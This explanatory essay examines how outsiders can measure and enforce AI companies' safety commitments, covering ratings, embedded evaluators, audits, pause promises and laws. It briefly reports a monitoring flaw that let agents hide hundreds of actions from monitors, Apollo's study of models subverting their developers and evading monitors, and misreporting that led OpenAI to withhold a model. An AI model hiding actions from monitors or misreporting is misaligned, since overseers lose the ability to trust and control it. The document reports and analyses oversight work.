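Employees often know how much safety progress their company has made, but telling outsiders can be risky. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it suspected of leaking information about its model designs to an outside researcher. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it didn't fire them for raising safety concerns. The three dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. One of them, Tomek Korbak,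 had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Even if OpenAI was right about the leak, other employees may now be more reluctant to talk to evaluators.

### Counting staff, compute and papers

People who can't observe safety directly often measure the resources a company puts into it. The simplest measure is the number of safety staff, but this depends on job titles. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could classify an engineer who does this as either safety staff or product staff. The count is also hard to interpret when a company grows. If a company goes from 50 safety staff among 1,000 employees to 75 among 3,000, the number of safety staff rises by 50 percent, but their share of the workforce halves.

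The share of computing power used for safety is harder to inflate with job titles, but it also needs a precise definition. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. If a company's computing power grows tenfold, 20 percent of the original amount is 2 percent of the new total. Jan Leike, who had helped lead that team, later claimed that OpenAI had not kept the promise. The Decoder reports that Sam Altman then reaffirmed a pledge of at least 20 percent of the company's computing resources for safety measures. This pledge differs from the first in covering any safety work and referring to the company's resources in general. Outsiders could not check either promise without the company's records and an agreed definition of safety work.

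Published papers show that a company does safety research, and other scientists can check the results. But the company chooses what to publish, and counting papers gives a minor result the same weight as a major one. Much of the current work tries to detect bad behaviour by studying a model's internal activity or reading its reasoning. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers questioned how much this protects anyone, because "detection is not prevention". Detection can help prevent harm if it leads someone to stop the model, but a paper can't show that anyone will.

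All of these measures track effort, so they are useful for identifying a company that spends almost nothing on safety. Above that level, they are poor triggers because a company can spend more without becoming safer.

### What outside ratings measure

Outside ratings combine many indicators of safety. For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each covering the domains they knew best and deciding for themselves how to weight each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then across domains, on a scale where an A is worth 4 points and an F 0.

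| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D | C− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C− | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | D− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | D− | F | D− |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | D | F | F |
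| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

Existential safety covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. The leading companies do worse on this than on their frameworks or governance. It may be their weakest area, but it is also the area where documents provide the least proof.

The institute acknowledges that it must assume official reports are truthful and that it often can't distinguish poor practice from poor transparency. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey. The institute can't assess how much companies spend on protecting model weights because they rarely disclose it. It also warns that its method may undervalue safety culture.

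Small changes between editions are hard to interpret. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C, but the institute had added two indicators and a new reviewer since the previous edition. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed. The difference between the top three companies and the bottom three is far more reliable than a fall of a third of a grade.

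SaferAI's December 2025 study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, is narrower and more detailed. The researchers scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria based on Campos and colleagues' method, and gave a supporting quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

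Most companies scored near zero on looking for unknown risks, and all scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audits. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but they calculated that a company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent.

The study scores companies on their written commitments. A company with the median score could triple it by copying its rivals' best commitments, even if it never carried them out. The scores date from late 2025, and several companies have updated their frameworks since.

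Both ratings put Anthropic first, but they aren't independent. The Future of Life Institute assessed frameworks using SaferAI's criteria and some of SaferAI's evidence, although the institute's own experts decided the grades. A funder could use either rating to rule out companies with no serious safety programme, but not to tell whether a company's models became safer over the past year.

### Evaluators inside the companies

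Some companies have begun to give outside evaluators internal access. OpenAI ran a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, in which METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, and that nobody could have found by reading OpenAI's framework.

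OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. The company said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also take in outside evaluators and give them "employee-like access".

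Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague, except customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories it defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

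METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Infobae describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR but can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

Excluding architecture protects a valuable secret, but it also withholds information relevant to safety. The researchers OpenAI fired had warned that new architectures could make models harder to understand and control. If Anthropic adopted such an architecture, METR might see how the model behaved without learning why it had become harder to monitor.

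Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people can't audit a frontier AI company. Krell works for a security vendor and doesn't estimate how many people would be enough, but six can't read everything a company of Anthropic's size produces. Bank examiners also represent a regulator that the bank can't dismiss, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

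OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi sets out the terms:

- Apollo Research will place a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, whether tests can provoke this, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. It will publish two reports.
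- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests missed. A broader assessment of the monitoring system still depends on an agreement about its scope.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both sides intend to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027.
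- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.

OpenAI's disclosure terms are stricter than Anthropic's. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that staff had skipped a test, OpenAI could refuse to confirm it. Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but readers still might not learn about the skipped test.

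OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to staff. Korbak called Altman's September promise an "overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

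The critics are right that this isn't employee-like access. The projects could still produce valuable evidence, especially METR's, because METR can set its own priorities within the training run. Goodfire's work, however, looks more like consulting than auditing, and thezvi notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. A funder or government would most need to know this before relying on those practices. METR's position at Anthropic is better suited to checking it, since METR can publish on the company's practices and incidents as well as on its models.

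### Audits required by law

A company can stop offering voluntary access, but large developers won't be able to decline the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 under Senate Bill 315. Yearly audits are still slow for this industry. At the pace of releases in early 2026, each audit would cover about seven models, most of which would already have successors.

An audit is also only as demanding as the standard it applies. Checking a developer only against its own framework would favour vague promises, as California's SB 53 does. That law sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, but what counts as a violation remains legally unclear, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The EU's code of practice goes further by requiring signatories to submit frameworks that meet specified criteria.

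Who chooses and pays the auditor may matter as much as the standard. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this in a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, published in 2013. Under the normal system, each plant hired its own environmental auditor, and auditors regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

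The safety of an AI company is much harder to remeasure than pollution, so rechecks would catch fewer false reports about safety. A state could still assign the auditors itself, pay them from a fee charged to developers, and have a second team repeat some of the tests.

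## Do developers keep their commitments when a trigger is reached?

An audit that finds a broken commitment can't undo the release of a dangerous model. So far, developers have mostly kept promises to add safeguards, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025 when they couldn't rule out that their models had crossed a threshold for biological risk. They have been less reliable about promises to withhold a model or stop development. xAI published a limit on model dishonesty and released a model that exceeded it the following week, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development. Stopping costs a company far more than adding safeguards, which probably explains much of the difference.

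### Why a sensible promise can be worth breaking

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the underlying problem in a 1977 paper, *Rules Rather than Discretion*. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best choice when someone announces it but not when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened. In one of their examples, a government wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't build dams there. People build anyway, because they foresee that once the houses exist, protecting them will be worth the cost of a dam.

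Suppose an AI developer promises to pause for six months if a model crosses a threshold. The promise is worth $300 million to the developer because it attracts staff and customers. The developer sees a 10 percent chance of having to pause, which would cost $2 billion, so the expected cost is $200 million and the promise looks worthwhile. If a model then crosses the threshold, the developer has already received most of the benefit. Keeping the promise costs $2 billion, while breaking it costs perhaps $500 million in lost trust. A company that cares only about money will break it. Staff and customers can do the same calculation beforehand, and if they do, the promise never earns the $300 million.

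A company whose leaders care enough about preventing the harm will pause when a trigger is reached, even if pausing hurts the company. Otherwise, the company must have more to lose by breaking its promise or less to lose by keeping it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into safety levels with required safeguards for each. If its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, the company would pause training until the safeguards were adequate. The October 2024 version let Anthropic lower its requirements if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and make the case for regulation to the US government.

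METR's original proposal for such policies had a similar escape clause. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), METR's policy director, explains that a company could continue if it believed the risk was already intolerable and that stopping would make things worse. It would have to notify the authorities, call for state intervention, and tell its employees and the public that the danger was no longer hypothetical. Painter thought companies' exact duties in this situation still needed to be worked out.

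In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third safety level, eight days before putting that level into effect for Claude Opus 4. The standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders who might steal the model's weights. The narrower standard may have been reasonable, but a requirement does little to bind a company that can rewrite it a week before it applies.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic now expects to delay development only if it has a significant lead over its competitors and considers the risk of catastrophe significant. The policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It replaces the old conditions with regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates.

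One goal in Anthropic's safety roadmap was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological safeguards that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" of meeting the target date of 1 January 2027. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run from April to September. This is useful progress, but Anthropic judged the result itself, and missing a roadmap goal doesn't automatically stop a release.

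Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. It also said that tests had proved less decisive than it had hoped, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to protect its models against the most capable states. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

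Critics can reply that Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. The promise was valuable because keeping it would require a sacrifice, and the company withdrew it as that sacrifice became more likely. Painter told Time that methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping pace with AI's abilities. He also worried that, without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually without any single moment that raised an alarm.

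Defenders argue that political support for slowing AI has been much weaker than the policy's designers hoped, and that the policy helped establish the practice of testing for dangerous abilities and adding matching safeguards, which has since influenced legislation. Changing a policy openly is also better than breaking it secretly. These are fair points, but they don't make the next promise more believable, because if competition justified withdrawing this one, it could justify withdrawing another.

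Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In October, it added a plan to produce a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

Anthropic slowed down even though no public rule required it to. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that the company postponed its next model's pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, from November to January so that it could first improve security and alignment. It will wait longer if it considers the improvements insufficient in January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part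 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards in response to a less careful rival, as long as this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risks have changed.

The reasoning is sound when attackers can already use an equally capable model without safeguards, because holding back a second one then protects few people. But the clause applies to each company's contribution separately. If five developers each raise the risk by 2 percent and each considers that too little to matter, together they raise it by about 10 percent. The clause also lets the least careful developer set the minimum for everyone else. Unlike Anthropic's 2024 clause, OpenAI's doesn't include asking the government to act among its conditions.

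OpenAI may also struggle to tell when the clause applies. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom, the company says it paused training in September without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. A developer that can't see its rivals' safeguards could invoke the clause by mistake or use the uncertainty as an excuse.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI planned the rewrite, but no new framework seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, classified Astra under the existing Preparedness Framework. OpenAI has since added safety cases and stricter reviews, and in September it was working on a framework for the safety cases. None of these announcements is known to have changed the clause on rivals, so the clause appears to remain in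 force.

### What a promise to halt leaves open

Conditions for halting are common in developers' written policies. In its December 2025 review of twelve policies, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Six companies had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Naver, Amazon and xAI covered only deployment, Magic and NVIDIA covered only development, and Cohere covered neither.

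The count is out of date because Anthropic has since revised its commitments. The number for development would fall to seven, unless Anthropic's much narrower promise to delay still counts.

A developer can also publish a condition without explaining how it would work. Meta promises to stop development if it judges that a model has reached its critical threshold and that it can't reduce the risk. It could still argue that one more month of work on safeguards might be enough. Microsoft describes its thresholds in words because it wants flexibility while the science is young. An outsider can't tell what a halt would involve without knowing who can order it, how soon it starts, whether employees may keep using the model, and what evidence would end it.

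Painter recalls hearing that a company of 30 people might have to move its entire staff from research to security to meet the requirements. For such a company, promising strong security could mean promising to halt its research, even if its policy doesn't mention a halt.

### Fixed rules and discretion

A fixed rule is hard to bend, but it is based only on the information that people expected to matter when they wrote it. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of misreporting that no published threshold covered. A company that could act only on its written thresholds would have had no reason to withhold the model.

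Discretion lets a company respond to unexpected problems, but the company can also use it to explain away problems that everybody foresaw. Discretion also makes good conduct hard to interpret. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts the company, and that circumstances sometimes force its choice in ways that aren't obvious. Anthropic's November delay may have been genuine restraint, but an outsider can't use it to predict what the company will do when it has more to lose.

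A policy can combine automatic restrictions with staff discretion. Crossing a threshold would always impose a minimum set of restrictions, and staff could add more for any reason but remove none. The minimum would have to be modest enough that developers could tolerate false alarms.

The policy also needs protection against sudden changes. Kydland and Prescott suggested that new economic rules might take effect only two years after legislators passed them, so that nobody could change a rule to suit immediate circumstances. Two years is too long for AI because thresholds go out of date sooner. A six-month delay only for changes that weaken requirements would still have prevented Anthropic from relaxing its security standard eight days before applying it. Stricter requirements could take effect at once.

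### Publicity and contracts

Publishing each decision makes broken promises easier to notice, which raises the expected cost of breaking them. If outsiders would discover only one breach in five, the expected loss from damaged trust in the earlier example falls from $500 million to $100 million. Publication could restore the full $500 million. That exceeds the cost of installing a promised $200 million safeguard, but not the cost of a promised $2 billion pause. To be useful, the record should include decisions to waive or reinterpret a threshold as well as decisions to release.

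A contract could add the missing penalty. The developer in the example could deposit $1.6 billion with an independent trustee and lose it if it released the model before meeting the agreed condition. Counting the lost trust, breaking the promise would then cost $2.1 billion, slightly more than the pause. The contract would have to prevent the developer from canceling the arrangement, and someone outside the company would have to decide whether it had met the condition. No major AI developer is known to have made such a deposit.

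### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies mainly on publicity. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026, making voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* describes the accord as a one-page document that creates no enforceable federal requirements.

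The Accord became more specific on 3 December, when officials and the companies set dates for some of its commitments. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
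| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The listed commitments are all process measures, such as hiring an auditor by New Year, which anyone will be able to check. None of them sets a result that would require a company to hold back a model. Each company also hires its own auditor, the arrangement that produced many false reports in Gujarat.

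A vague commitment can also replace a stricter one. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that OpenAI presented its November agreements with evaluators as a way of meeting the Accord, without mentioning Altman's September promise of employee-like access. The agreements may well satisfy the Accord, but they fall short of what Altman promised.

The Accord could still gain some legal force indirectly. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can gradually shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. If a model caused harm, a victim's lawyers might argue that a careful developer would have had the controls six major companies promised.

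### A standards body run by the industry

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a more permanent organisation, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the companies were working on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they hoped to launch it, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They don't appear to have launched it yet.

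According to 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, SAFA would specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. These functions would address real weaknesses. For example, a common definition of adequate safeguards would make it much easier to tell whether OpenAI's clause on careless rivals applied.

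SAFA's planners hadn't decided whether it would test models itself, how it would share work with the government's testing centre, or who could join. They expected the first round of assessments to leave out Meta and many open-source developers, who could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. Leaving them out would leave careful developers exposed to the competition that Anthropic blamed for its change of policy. Some people in the industry worry instead that the founders could use the standards to keep competitors out.

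SAFA is modeled on FINRA, the body that regulates stockbrokers in the United States. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the industry, and most firms that trade securities with the public have to belong to it. Federal law gives it this power, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. A voluntary body would have neither the legal power nor the government oversight, so a company that disliked a ruling could leave and still sell its models.

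Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an AI safety body backed by the US government, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). 李 reports that the White House drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed it. The administration then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

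### Promises that depend on rivals

If every major developer agreed to pause at the same threshold, each promise would be cheaper to keep because customers would have fewer places to go. In the earlier example, the cost of pausing might fall from $2 billion to $400 million, less than the $500 million cost of breaking the promise.

Small doubts about rivals can undo this advantage. Suppose the developer has three rivals, each with an independent 90 percent chance of pausing, and a single defector is enough to bring back the full $2 billion cost. All three will pause only 73 percent of the time, and the expected cost of pausing is:

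0.73 × $400 million + 0.27 × $2 billion = about $830 million

The developer will again prefer to break its promise. Pausing would be the better choice only if each rival were at least about 98 percent likely to keep its own promise.

A developer that promises a six-month pause risks less if it can resume as soon as a rival breaks the agreement. If it would notice the breach within a month, it would lose about one month instead of six. That makes the promise easier to accept, but everyone loses the protection of the pause when one company defects. The companies would also need to inspect each other, or let someone else do so, because a secret training run is harder to notice than a new product.

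After OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, Zvi suggested that Anthropic also hold back its most capable models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or someone else caught up. He didn't ask Anthropic to announce this, because an open agreement between competitors to withhold products could violate antitrust law. Any restraint by Anthropic was brief, since it released Fable 5.2 six weeks later, eight days before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

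Zvi argues that companies avoid the antitrust problem if they agree to a restriction in response to a law or lawsuit. He cites Florida's attorney general, who asked a court in September to halt ChatGPT's development until it had guardrails approved by a third party. OpenAI replied that it was open to policies that covered the whole industry.

### Binding promises by law

A law can penalise a company for breaking a promise and make the promise less costly to keep by holding rivals to the same rule. California's SB 53 includes penalties, but its maximum fine of $1 million per violation would barely affect a decision about a $2 billion pause. The law requires a developer to follow its current framework, but lets it change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

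EU law is stronger on both counts. The code of practice requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, so a company can't keep only thresholds that its models have already passed. Fines under the EU AI Act can reach 3 percent of a developer's worldwide revenue, or $1.8 billion for a company with $60 billion in sales. Added to $500 million in lost trust, that fine would make the pause in the example worth keeping. The deterrent depends on whether officials would treat the broken promise as a violation and impose a fine near the maximum.

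Amodei's November proposals would go further by letting a public authority decide. Mynavi News reports that the authority could block training or deployment of a model that failed to meet the safety standard for its level of ability. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own, during which it may still use the model for safety and security research. The shorter wait is consistent with the problem the law is meant to solve, since a long wait puts a developer at a much greater disadvantage when its rivals don't have to observe it.

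Some critics think even the full proposal is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. A ban avoids arguments about when a company may resume, but someone would still have to decide which systems it covers.

Governments can be time-inconsistent too, as Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example shows. A government that promises to halt dangerous models may hesitate when that means stopping its country's leading company while a foreign rival continues. Many countries dealt with a similar temptation in monetary policy by giving interest-rate decisions to independent central banks, whose governors are hard for politicians to dismiss. An AI regulator would need comparable protection, and its own testers so that it didn't have to rely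 on the developer to report that the trigger had been reached.
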